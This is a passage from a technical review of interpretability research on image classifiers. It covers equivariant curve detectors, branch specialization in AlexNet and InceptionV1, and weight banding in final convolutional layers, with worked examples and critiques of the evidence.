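Suppose an early and a later layer each have four curve detectors, oriented 90 degrees apart. Each later detector has a weight of 1 from the early detector at the same orientation and −0.5 from the one at the opposite orientation. The other weights are zero. These numbers are invented, and each stands in for a grid of weights in a real network.

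| Later detector | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 180° | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Now take an image with a strong curve at 0 degrees, to which the early detectors respond with (4, 1, 2, 0). The later detectors compute

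0°: 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3
90°: 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1
180°: 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0
270°: 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which ReLU replaces with 0

The output is (3, 1, 0, 0). Rotating the image by 90 degrees changes the early activations to (0, 4, 1, 2), and the same calculation then produces (0, 3, 1, 0), which is the first output shifted one place to the right.

The result holds for any input. Let P be the operation that moves every entry of a list one place along, and let W be the matrix. Because of the pattern in its rows, WP = PW. ReLU treats each entry separately, so it does not matter whether one reorders the list before or after applying it. Therefore, for any early activations a,

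ReLU(W P a) = ReLU(P W a) = P ReLU(W a)

If the detectors have biases, these must be equal as well.

The example also suggests that inhibition can remove false signals. The curve is at 0 degrees, so the early response of 2 at 180 degrees is false, and the negative weight removes it. *Curve Detectors* describes such signals in the real network, where curve detectors in the third convolutional layer and the first Inception module respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers call these responses echoes. The ten curve detectors in the second Inception module have no echoes. Inhibition from the opposite orientation would remove them, although the toy example cannot show that it is the only cause of their absence.

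### Motifs

Olah and colleagues call equivariance a circuit motif, a term that Cammarata borrowed from systems biology. Biologists use it for small wiring patterns that recur in networks of genes or nerve cells. Understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every network that contains it. *Zoom In* gives two other examples from InceptionV1: superposition, and "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several versions of an object separately and then combines them, as it does with dog heads.

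In biology, a pattern usually counts as a motif only if it occurs more often than in comparable random networks. Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea but collected striking examples without calculating how many similar-looking sets of weights would arise by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain ten curve detectors with matching wiring, but it is harder to dismiss for a single mirrored pair among thousands of neurons.

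### The network with sixteen rotations

Olah and colleagues made one check beyond InceptionV1. If they had correctly identified which features come in rotated copies, a network built to contain such copies should learn the same features. They used ImageNet to train a network loosely based on InceptionV1. Its design forced half of the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotations and the other half to be invariant to rotation, but training determined what the neurons detected.

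In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned counterparts of many large families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps (which the researchers call divots) and fur that parts in a particular direction. Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful and far from trivial prediction, and some protection against fooling themselves with qualitative evidence.

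The experiment provides useful but limited evidence. A neuron that is invariant to rotation cannot detect a curve at one particular angle, so any oriented curve detectors in this network had to be in the rotating half. The experiment shows that these features still formed under the constraint, and that one template was enough for each family. The researchers matched the features by eye and did not report how many families had no counterpart.

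The paper also describes the network's accuracy on test images as "abysmal". The network had not been tuned, so this does not show that forced rotation harms a classifier. But a network that performed well might have learned different features.

### One template for many neurons

Equivariance gives researchers less to interpret. In the worked example, four numbers determine all sixteen weights. Two real families of ten neurons have 100 grids of weights between them, but if the symmetry is exact, researchers need to study only ten, one for each difference in angle. Where a single directionless feature feeds a family of ten, they need to study one grid instead of ten. Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a program with the same function pasted in many places, where one needs to understand the function only once.

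Equivariance matters most in the early layers, where the researchers believe the vast majority of features are equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. They hoped the right equivariant design might reduce the work of understanding early vision by another factor of ten. Studying the curve detector family alone took them months, though they had expected it to take a week.

A family saves work only after someone has found it, which in 2020 meant going through the neurons by hand. The copies are also inexact. One member may have slightly different wiring or an exception of its own, which a researcher who studies only the template will miss. In the worked example, if the 180-degree detector lacked its inhibitory weight, the first image would produce (3, 1, 2, 0), while the rotated image would still produce (0, 3, 1, 0), which is no longer a shifted copy. A researcher who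 tested only the rotated image would not notice the difference.

Olah and colleagues also chose their examples for clarity. They selected the four curve detectors in their diagram for clean weights and even spacing, and the hue detectors for a simple circuit. Some other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The examples therefore show that symmetric circuits exist in InceptionV1, but not how symmetric a typical circuit is. Distill presented the whole series as early-stage exploratory research. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* describes existing demonstrations of learned equivariant features as qualitative.

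It is also unclear how broadly the term "equivariance" should apply. Olah and colleagues include dog-head detectors that differ in snout length, matching detectors for humans and dogs, and, in a network trained to recognize places, units that differ in camera perspective. They acknowledge that these are not classical forms of equivariance but consider them essentially the same phenomenon. However, rotating an image far enough returns it to its starting position, while lengthening a snout never returns it to its original length, and no simple operation on pixels turns a photograph of a person into one of a dog. Anyone can test the equation for rotation by turning the image, but testing it for snout length requires someone to specify what the transformation does to an image. Without such a test, almost any two related features could count as copies of each other.

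## How parallel branches take on different features, 2021

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's second module have similar wiring. They also all belong to the same one of the module's four parallel branches, as does every other curve-related neuron that researchers identified in that layer. In *Branch Specialization*, published in April 2021, Voss and colleagues reported similar groupings in several image classifiers. They argued that dividing a network into branches only makes an existing organization visible.

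Parallel branches do not share activations until they rejoin, and features of one kind often occur in the same branch, a pattern called branch specialization. In an undivided layer, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a curve detector is as likely to be neuron 5 as neuron 400. Olah was the first of the researchers to notice this specialization, using an early version of Microscope, a tool for browsing the neurons in a layer. The researchers say they would not have found the pattern without the tool.

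### Nine colour detectors and thirty curve features

Szegedy and colleagues gave the branches in each InceptionV1 module different window sizes so that the network would process an image at several scales at once. They chose 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows mainly for convenience. The design doesn't assign colour, curves or any other kind of feature to a particular branch.

| Branch | Neurons in mixed3a | Neurons in mixed3b | Neurons in mixed4a |
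|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| 3×3 | 128 | 192 | 208 |
| 5×5 | 32 | 96 | 48 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Whole module | 256 | 480 | 512 |

Large windows require a lot of computation, so the 5×5 branch of mixed3a first reduces its 192 input channels to 16. Its 32 output neurons compute their features from only those 16 channels.

Voss and colleagues sorted the neurons of the first two modules by what they detect and looked at which kinds were in the 5×5 branch. In mixed3a this branch specializes in colour. It has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, but these include all nine that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. In mixed3b it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that relate to curves, among them detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has more than its share of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which use some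 of the same components as curves.

Suppose the nine colour detectors had landed at random among the 256 places. The first would have a 32 in 256 chance of falling in the 5×5 branch. If it did, 31 of the remaining 255 places would be in that branch, and so on down to the ninth:

(32/256) × (31/255) × (30/254) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The chance that random placement would put all nine features in the branch is about 2.5 in a billion, which the researchers put at less than 1 in 10⁸. On average, random placement would put only about one of the nine there. It would put six of the 30 curve features in their branch on average, and the chance of all 30 landing there is about 2 × 10⁻²³.

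The calculation does not account for how the researchers chose their categories. They defined them by hand after looking at the branches, and it is easier to leave a doubtful neuron out of a category if it lies in the wrong branch. But small adjustments of this kind would not remove the effect. If the researchers had classed a tenth detector outside the branch as something else, the chance of finding at least nine of the ten inside would still be only about 2 in 100 million. Even if they had picked the most striking of 10,000 combinations of category and branch, each as unlikely as the original result, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 1 in 40,000.

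The assumption that each detector's branch is independent of the others' is more of a problem. The nine detectors resemble one another and probably draw on the same earlier features, so training may place them as a group. If they always end up together, the chance that all nine are in this branch is 1 in 8. The tiny probabilities are therefore good evidence that similar features are not distributed independently, but they do not show that colour belongs in this particular branch or would end up there again after retraining.

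The researchers had not fully classified the neurons in mixed4a, so they could only suggest that its 5×5 branch specializes in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) later found examples that support this suggestion. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also used sparse autoencoders and confirmed that curve features concentrate in mixed3b's 5×5 branch, although many other features are spread across branches.

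### Window size

The 5×5 branch also has a larger window than its neighbours. This alone might explain why curves gather there, since a curve detector has to combine edges over a wide area. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this, but their comparison of mixed3a and mixed3b suggests that window size isn't the only factor. The two modules are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, so if only window size mattered, we would expect both 5×5 branches to contain curves and colour. They saw no curves in mixed3a's 5×5 branch and no colour in mixed3b's.

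So window size may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. The comparison covers only two modules of one trained network, which also differ in their inputs and in the share of neurons in the 5×5 branch. AlexNet is a clearer case, because its two halves had the same design and still separated colour from edges.

In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) studied how parallel branches specialise, using small networks and artificial images of Gabor patterns. One network had to estimate the angle of the stripes and the average colour of the image. It had a convolutional branch, well suited to detecting edges, and a fully connected branch, well suited to averaging over the whole image. After training, they silenced one branch at a time and found that in all ten runs the convolutional branch had taken on the angle and the fully connected branch the colour. Silencing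 the fully connected branch left the average angle error at 0.0074, while silencing the convolutional branch raised it to 0.3367, as high as when they silenced both.

They then trained a network with two identical convolutional branches to estimate the angle and size of the pattern. These branches also specialized, though less completely. The average angle error over five runs was 0.008 with both branches working, 0.050 with only one and 0.272 with only the other. A branch's design can therefore determine which task it takes on, but branches specialize even when they have the same design. The experiment is only a rough guide to image classifiers, because these networks had a separate output and error for each task, whereas AlexNet and InceptionV1 were trained on a single classification task.

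### A proposed feedback loop

Voss and colleagues offer the intuition that a positive feedback loop during training amplifies small random differences between the branches' starting weights.

In a network with two parallel branches, each with an early layer and a late layer, the early filters in one branch may by chance start out slightly more responsive to colour. A late neuron in that branch can then reduce the network's errors faster by detecting something colourful than by detecting an edge. As it begins to detect colour, training adjusts the early filters to make them more useful for that task. The improved filters make colour more useful for the other late neurons to detect too, so the imbalance grows. The other branch can come to specialise in edges in the same way.

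The researchers also describe the effect in terms of communication. If a network has to be split into parts with limited communication between them, it makes sense for similar features to be in the same part, because they probably need more of the same information.

A loop of this kind requires at least two trained layers in a branch. AlexNet's first two layers meet this condition. InceptionV1's 3×3 and 5×5 branches do too, but its 1×1 and pooling branches have only one trained layer each. Specialization also depends on how the network is trained. When Li and Deza switched between the angle and size tasks after every pass through the data, each branch took over one task, but both branches contributed to both tasks when the switch came after every ten passes. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) later gave a mathematical account of the role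 of gradient descent, the standard training method.

The loop explains why two branches learn different features, but not why they divide the features in a particular way. If only the random starting weights mattered, one run might separate colour from edges and the next might separate horizontal from vertical edges.

### The same division in different networks

The division between colour and edges appeared again when Voss and colleagues retrained AlexNet, and feature visualization showed that it extends to the second layer. Other architectures developed the same split when their first few layers had two branches, as did networks trained on other photographs, such as the scenes in the Places dataset. Branches that specialize in curves also seemed to be common, though the researchers had examined this carefully only in mixed3b and called their other evidence for it anecdotal. They did not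 report how many networks they trained or measure how complete each split was, so it is unclear how often the pattern fails.

They proposed that networks without branches already contain two groups of features that are only weakly connected. If a designer added branches, each group would settle into a different branch. If this is right, the groups should be visible in the weights of a network without branches.

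### Looking for hidden branches

The researchers tested this on the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. Each of these layers has 64 channels, and the second uses 1×1 windows, so a single weight connects each pair of channels. The test has four steps:

1. Arrange the weights in a table W, with a row for each first-layer neuron and a column for each second-layer neuron.
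2. Replace each weight with its absolute value. This keeps the strength of the connection and ignores whether it excites or inhibits.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, |W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest first. In each pattern, u has one number for every first-layer neuron, v has one for every second-layer neuron, and σ is the strength.
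4. Plot the first-layer neurons by their numbers in u₁ and u₂. Neurons that are close together in the plot tend to connect to the same neurons in the next layer.

The leading pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, both in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The next pattern appeared to follow frequency, or how fine a filter's stripes are. These are the researchers' interpretations, and the labels on their plots have question marks.

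The frequency result led to the prediction that branches might also divide by frequency if the first layer had more than two of them. Voss and colleagues trained a small ImageNet model with four first-layer branches and an otherwise roughly InceptionV1-like design. One branch developed high-frequency black-and-white filters, another developed medium-frequency filters that were mostly black and white, a third developed medium-frequency colour filters, and the fourth developed low-frequency colour filters. This is the best evidence that the decomposition had found something relevant to branches, though it comes from a single model.

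A small invented example helps to show what the method can establish. Suppose two edge filters and two colour filters have these absolute weights to four later neurons:

| | Later edge 1 | Later edge 2 | Later colour 1 | Later colour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge filter 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour filter 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Colour filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

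The decomposition produces two patterns. The stronger one is 2 in every cell, the average weight. The weaker one adds 1 where the types match and subtracts 1 where they differ. So the division into groups appears in the weaker pattern, even though it is obvious from the table.

This happens because a table without negative entries always has a leading pattern that can be written without negative numbers, and that pattern largely reflects which neurons have strong connections overall. Subtracting the average first would make the division the leading pattern. Voss and colleagues do not mention this step, although their list of contributions calls the method "weight PCA", and PCA (principal component analysis) normally includes it. If they skipped it, colour may have come first partly because colour filters generally have stronger or weaker weights than edge filters. That would be weaker evidence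 for two separate groups.

In the example, a quarter of the total weight also runs between the two groups. A clear pattern in the decomposition does not mean these connections could be cut without harming the network. The researchers reported none of the checks needed to show that: measuring how much weight crosses between the groups, comparing it with an untrained or shuffled network, and testing the network with those connections removed.

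The evidence supports the claim that colour and edge filters in an undivided network already tend to connect to different neurons. It does not establish the broader claim, in the introduction to *Branch Specialization*, that branches are "simply reifying structures that otherwise exist", because branches could make this separation much sharper than it would otherwise be. The test also covers only the first two layers, so it provides no evidence that the curve features of mixed3b would form a separate group without a branch.

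### Residual blocks and AlexNet's later layers

Residual networks have no labelled branches, but Voss and colleagues argue that they can behave as though they do. Each block in such a network adds its output to its input. If x₀ is the input to two successive blocks f₁ and f₂, the result is

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

When f₁ makes only a small change, f₂ receives almost the same input as f₁ did, and the two blocks work nearly in parallel. f₂ can still use f₁'s output, so they are not strictly branches. The researchers typically saw block specialization in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, where they suspect a block's exact position matters less. They gave no counts for these blocks comparable to those for InceptionV1.

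Ordinary branches need many weights to mix their outputs. If the argument is right, residual networks need fewer to exchange information between branches, because their blocks all read from and add to one shared sum. Voss and colleagues concluded that researchers should pay close attention to the neurons inside the blocks. They expected each neuron in the shared sum to have more unrelated meanings and so be harder to interpret.

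The researchers found no clear overall split in AlexNet's divided fourth and fifth layers. They saw what looked like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each contained in one half. Chance alone would produce many of these clusters. Five related neurons in the fourth layer, which has 192 in each half, would all land in the same half about one time in 16.

Voss and colleagues note that later layers show specialization most clearly when a branch is a small part of the layer, as in InceptionV1, because it can then concentrate on a few kinds of feature. Half of AlexNet's first layer is enough to hold most of the edge filters or most of the colour filters. AlexNet's later layers contain many more kinds of feature, so each half has to hold a wide mixture. The weak result for these layers could mean that they have little specialization, or only that it is hard to see.

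### Comparisons with the brain

Voss and colleagues compared specialized branches to brain regions with consistent functions, such as the auditory cortex and Broca's area, while noting that they had no expertise in neuroscience. The researcher Patrick Mineault suggested to them a closer comparison with V2, the second main area of the visual cortex. They describe V2 as having one type of stripe that responds to orientation or brightness and another that contains colour-selective cells, much like the two halves of AlexNet.

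Hubel and Livingstone (1987), in *Segregation of form, color, and stereopsis in primate area 18*, recorded from cells in macaques and squirrel monkeys and distinguished three types of stripe. Cells in the thin stripes often respond to colour contrasts and are not selective for orientation. Cells in the thick stripes respond to orientation, and most also respond to differences between the two eyes' images, which indicate depth. Cells in the pale stripes also respond to orientation, and more than half respond best to lines of limited length. Each type of stripe receives its input from a different part of the primary visual cortex. The stripes therefore get some of their specialization from the previous stage, whereas both halves of AlexNet start from the same image.

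Ai, Lin and colleagues (2025) scanned V2 in ten people for *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture*. They found stripes for colour and depth that reappeared in repeat scans, but no clear stripes for natural textures, so even in V2 not every visual property has its own region.

In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes found it striking that branches specialize without branch-specific rules. Many neuroscientists, they wrote, would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. The results suggested to them that the mechanisms that first separate the pathways might matter most. Their main example was the visual system, where the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream represents their location. They also asked whether disrupting units in a branched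 network could help researchers study diseases that affect particular groups of neurons.

InceptionV1 fits their interpretation less well than AlexNet does, because its branches were designed with different window sizes. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, provided a closer test. They trained a network with two identical pathways to predict what comes next in videos, then compared its activity with recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. One pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The two-pathway network matched the most dorsal area much better than a single-pathway network did, but the two networks matched the other dorsal area about equally well. Networks trained to label the actions in videos matched only the ventral areas, so separate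 pathways were not enough without a suitable training objective.

*Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) reports that networks able to choose among processing units of different complexity for each task did not form stable pathways automatically. Stable pathways formed only when the researchers penalized complex routes, adjusted the penalty according to performance, and randomly disabled units during training. But these networks could combine their units freely, while AlexNet's halves could not communicate between the first and second layers.

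Brains also differ from these networks in that their two streams have the same roles from person to person, while AlexNet's two processors could swap roles between runs. *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks* (Bakhtiari, 2022) reported that the pathways in the video network could also swap roles, depending mainly on slight differences in their random starting weights. Training one pathway on self-motion beforehand was enough to control the outcome. If a brain developed in this way, a small initial bias might be enough to determine which stream took which role.

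## Horizontal bands in final-layer weights, 2021

The stripes of weight banding are obvious as soon as someone plots the weights of the right layer, whereas researchers can recognize equivariant families and specialized branches only after working out what many neurons detect. Ludwig Schubert discovered the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. Michael Petrov then investigated when they occur, and *Weight Banding* reported the results in April 2021.

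The stripes appear in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 (a residual network) and VGG19 (a 19-layer network without branches), but not in AlexNet. They are not always perfectly horizontal, and the central stripe sometimes has extra weight in its middle.

### Drawing the weights of a hidden layer

A neuron in a late layer has far more input channels than the three in a colour image. *Visualizing Weights* recommends reducing the input channels to three with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the method that separated fine from coarse texture in the high-low frequency detectors.

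For one neuron, let w[p, i] be the weight at window position p from input channel i. The factorization approximates this table with two smaller ones:

w[p, i] ≈ A[p, 1]·B[1, i] + A[p, 2]·B[2, i] + A[p, 3]·B[3, i]

Each row of B describes a weighted group of input channels, and A gives the strength of each group at each position. The three columns of A become the red, green and blue values of a small picture. Two tables without negative entries could not reproduce inhibitory (negative) weights, so the researchers use a "one-sided" version, which allows negative entries in one of the tables. The order of the three groups is arbitrary, so a further rule matches the colours across neurons. The researchers also sorted each layer's neurons by the similarity of their pictures, which makes clusters of similar weights easier to see.

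The method is unlikely to create the stripes by itself. It treats the window positions as an unordered list, so nothing in it favors rows over columns, and the same kind of picture of mixed3a shows no stripes. But the pictures don't show what the input channels detect, so two neurons with identical stripes may respond to quite different things.

### Vertical position and pooling

InceptionV1 and ResNet50 end with global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) introduced as a replacement for large fully connected layers. Pooling has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit. It also averages each channel over the whole image, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object is.

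Vertical position is often informative in photographs, where the sky is usually above the ground. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the network learns bands to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise discard. A horizontally striped filter weights the left and right of its window alike but the top, middle and bottom differently.

In an invented example of how this could work, a column of an image has three positions. In one image, feature A is at the top and feature B is in the middle, and in another their positions are swapped. Each feature has the same average in both images, so pooling them directly would lose their order. A neuron then has a weight of 1 from A in the position above, a weight of 1 from B in its own position, and a bias of −1. Anything outside the image counts as zero.

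| Image | Stage | Top | Middle | Bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | Before ReLU | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| A above B | After ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B above A | Before ReLU | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| B above A | After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After ReLU, the averages differ, so the order of the features survives pooling. Before ReLU, they are identical. This is true of convolution in general, apart from effects at the edges of the image:

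average of Σ W[u, v, i] · a(i, x + u, y + v) = Σᵢ ( Σ W[u, v, i] ) · average of aᵢ

The inner sum on the right is the total weight from channel i, so rearranging the weights within the window does not change the average. Without ReLU or the image's edges, bands therefore could not carry information through pooling. The neuron in the example detects that A is above B, but not whether the pair is near the top or the bottom of the image. Petrov and colleagues likewise describe the bands as encoding relative vertical position.

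### Experiments on a simplified network

To find out what causes banding, the researchers built a small network that was easy to modify. It had six groups of convolutions separated by pooling layers. At the end, global average pooling reduced a 7-by-7 grid to 512 numbers, and a fully connected layer turned these into 1,001 outputs. The researchers trained the network for 90 passes through ImageNet. Bands reliably appeared in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before that.

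They then changed one thing at a time. The weight counts below follow from the sizes of the layers and leave out biases.

| Change | Weights in the fully connected layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million | Horizontal bands in 5b |
| Rotate the training images by 90° | 0.5 million | Vertical bands in 5b |
| Remove global average pooling | 25.1 million (49 times as many) | No bands in 5b |
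| Average along each row only | 3.6 million (7 times as many) | No bands in 5b, clear bands in 5a |

The rotation experiment is the most convincing. When the photographs were rotated, the bands turned with them, although the architecture and the number of weights stayed the same. A software bug or numerical problem that favoured one direction would have produced horizontal bands again, so the direction of the bands must come from the photographs.

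Removing the pooling step also had a clear effect, but the cause is harder to identify because the new network had 49 times as many weights in its fully connected layer and overfitted its training images. The bands may have disappeared because the network no longer had to preserve vertical position through pooling, or because such a large final layer could fit the training data without much help from the convolutions. AlexNet is consistent with the first explanation. Its fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and those weights vary strongly with height in the image.

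Averaging along rows is a gentler change, which discards horizontal position but keeps vertical position available to the fully connected layer. If bands exist to protect vertical position from the final pooling step, they should no longer be needed, and they did disappear from 5b. But layer 5a had clear bands resembling those in the original network's 5b, which surprised the researchers. The hypothesis does not obviously explain why 5a should have bands when vertical position can reach the classifier anyway. The earlier pooling layers might be part of the reason, since they also discard some spatial detail. How far the bands moved is also uncertain, because the unmodified network usually had some in 5a already.

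Several other modifications left the bands in place.

### InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19

Petrov and colleagues repeated the two main experiments on three standard architectures, training each from scratch. When they rotated the images, the bands rotated too in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights looked much the same.

*Weight Banding* does not explain this exception. VGG19 may never have depended on global average pooling. In its original design, a small local pooling step passes a 7 by 7 grid to the fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently. If the researchers kept that design, bands can form without global average pooling, and the contrast with AlexNet needs another explanation.

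The direction of the bands depends on the orientation of the training images, and their presence usually depends on pooling. The researchers judged the results mainly from pictures of the weights, although they also clustered normalized weights to compare types of band across experiments. They did not report how many times they trained each version.

None of these experiments tests whether a network uses its bands. The rotation result shows that the weights reflect something about the images, and Petrov and colleagues take this to mean that the bands encode useful information. But training can leave traces of the data that have little effect on a network's answers. A direct test would replace each weight with the average for its input channel across the rows of the window. This would erase the bands while preserving each channel's total weight, and any loss of accuracy would show how much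 the network relied on the bands.

It is also unknown whether bands improve accuracy. Petrov and colleagues say it is unclear whether they are "good" or "bad". Channels that must encode position may have less capacity to represent relationships between features, so a network that carried spatial information more efficiently might perform better without bands.

### How networks encode position

The hypothesis requires some spatial information to survive global average pooling. A few months after *Weight Banding*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that it can.

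They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The network's last step was global average pooling, with one output channel for each cell. A second network had a similar design but randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, before a final linear layer. The researchers also trained both types of network to recognize the object in the photograph, which belonged to one of ten categories. These are the accuracies when they padded the edges of the image with zeros:

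| Grid | Location | Location, shuffled | Object | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Pooling can preserve information about position. Islam and colleagues also conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, while object identity largely does not. The evidence for this contrast is weaker, because the object task always had ten possible answers while the location task had 9, 25 or 49. On the smallest grid, where the two tasks had about the same number of answers, the shuffled network was slightly more accurate on location than on objects.

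These networks had learned to report location, which ordinary classifiers are not directly trained to do. The researchers therefore also added a small readout to a residual network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained only the readout. It could recover the photograph's location from the pooled channels. This setup is closer to the one in which bands form, but the experiment did not identify the weights responsible, and the researchers did not examine banding.

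Absolute position may come from the edges of the image. A convolution's output depends only on the values inside its window, not on where the window is in the image. Near the border, however, the window extends past the image, and designers usually fill the gap with zeros. Islam and colleagues review earlier experiments, including their own from 2020, which found that this zero padding is a major source of position information. A network could combine these edge signals with the relative position that bands encode, but nobody appears to have tested this.

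Islam and colleagues also tested whether a network relies on position. They took a network that labels every pixel in street scenes, ranked its 2,048 final channels by how much their average activation changed when the image was mirrored, and set the highest-ranked channels to zero. Removing 500 of these channels lowered the network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, from 74.0% to 64.7%. Removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Research on banding lacks an ablation of this kind. The result may not carry over to banding, because mirroring reveals left-right differences while bands concern height, and because labelling pixels depends on location more than classifying a whole photograph does.

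Classifiers may need less of this information. When Islam and colleagues trained a network to produce similar pooled activations for shifted versions of the same image, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, stayed at 72.6%. The consistency of its predictions under shifts of up to eight pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. The network could therefore become less sensitive to exact position without losing accuracy. However, small shifts do not change which features are above which, so the result does not show that classifiers can do without the information in bands.

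### Newer networks and depthwise filters

No one appears to have published a replication of weight banding since 2021, in either the original architectures or newer ones, although an informal replication could easily have gone unnoticed. Several groups have found other regularities in the weights of whole layers.

A convolutional neuron has a separate grid of weights for each input channel. Before banding was reported, *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) found that many of these grids in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50 followed a common "blueprint". *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022) found that some models have layers with little variety in their filter patterns.

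Most later work concerns depthwise convolution, in which each spatial filter applies to only one input channel and a separate 1×1 convolution mixes the channels. Each filter is a single grid of numbers, so one can display it without NMF. Modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt use large depthwise filters, typically 7 by 7, which make spatial patterns easier to see.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*, came closest to the subject of banding. They displayed depthwise filters from several small image classifiers and found that those in the last layers often resembled blur filters, which average neighbouring positions. This pattern differs from horizontal banding because a blur filter acts the same way horizontally and vertically. Like Petrov and colleagues, they attributed the unusual last layer to global pooling, but did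 not test this by retraining the networks without pooling.

In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) calculated how the weights at each pair of positions in the window vary together across a layer's filters. These covariances formed a highly regular pattern in ConvNeXt and in ConvMixer, another network with large depthwise filters. Strong weights were concentrated near the centre of the window in early layers and spread outwards with depth.

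They then drew random filters from a distribution with the same statistics and used them as starting weights for new networks:

new filter ~ Normal( μ, Σ )

Here μ is the layer's average filter and Σ is the table. These networks usually trained better than networks with standard random weights, even when the statistics came from a narrower or shallower model. Unlike the research on banding, this test shows that a layer-wide pattern is useful to a network, at least as a starting point. Trockman and colleagues also wrote a formula for Σ that required no trained network and usually worked at least as well. The formula uses round, bell-shaped patterns that are the same along rows and columns, so any benefit from it does not come from horizontal bands.

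Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sorted individual filters by shape. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number. They used more than a million filters for each window size and labelled the recurring shapes by hand. The main shapes were a bright or dark spot surrounded by the opposite sign, the slopes of such a spot, and a cross. The method matched 97% of the filters in a small ConvNeXt V2 to one of these shapes, but only 57% in a ConvMixer, whose filters were noisier.

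Crosses became more common with depth in ConvNeXt V2 and made up nearly all the recognized shapes in its final convolutional layer. They extend as far horizontally as vertically, unlike the stripes that *Weight Banding* might lead one to expect in this network, which also averages over all positions before classifying. However, the researchers were not looking for bands, and depthwise filters cannot compare different channels at different heights the way the neuron in the earlier example does. The result suggests that banding may not extend to every modern design, but it does not refute the findings for older ones.

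Babaiee and colleagues also reported that ordinary convolutional filters, including those of ResNet and VGG, had no visible structure. This need not contradict *Weight Banding*, because their examples were random filters from all layers. The bands are concentrated in the last few layers and appear when NMF combines the weights from many input channels.

EfficientNet-B4 provides a closer parallel to banding. One of its middle layers contained many filters with a solid square in one corner, a shape that was rare elsewhere. The researchers trained the network twice more with different random starting weights, and both runs showed a similar trend. They suspect that the small 5×5 window displaces the square from the centre, but they do not know why these filters are concentrated in particular layers.

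*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, searched for a small set of shapes that could replace all the depthwise filters in a trained network. It replaced each filter with a·s + b, where s is the best-fitting shape from the set and a and b are fitted numbers. With eight shapes, the largest ConvNeXt V2 scored 82.8% on ImageNet without retraining, down from 86.3% with its original 49,632 filters. Eight random shapes reduced its accuracy to 0.09%.

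They also trained networks from scratch with the eight shapes fixed. A small ConvNeXt V2 reached 82.7% accuracy this way and 82.5% when it learned its own filters. This shows that the eight shapes are sufficient, but not that training always converges on them. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the learned filters with idealized mathematical versions and obtained almost the same accuracy.

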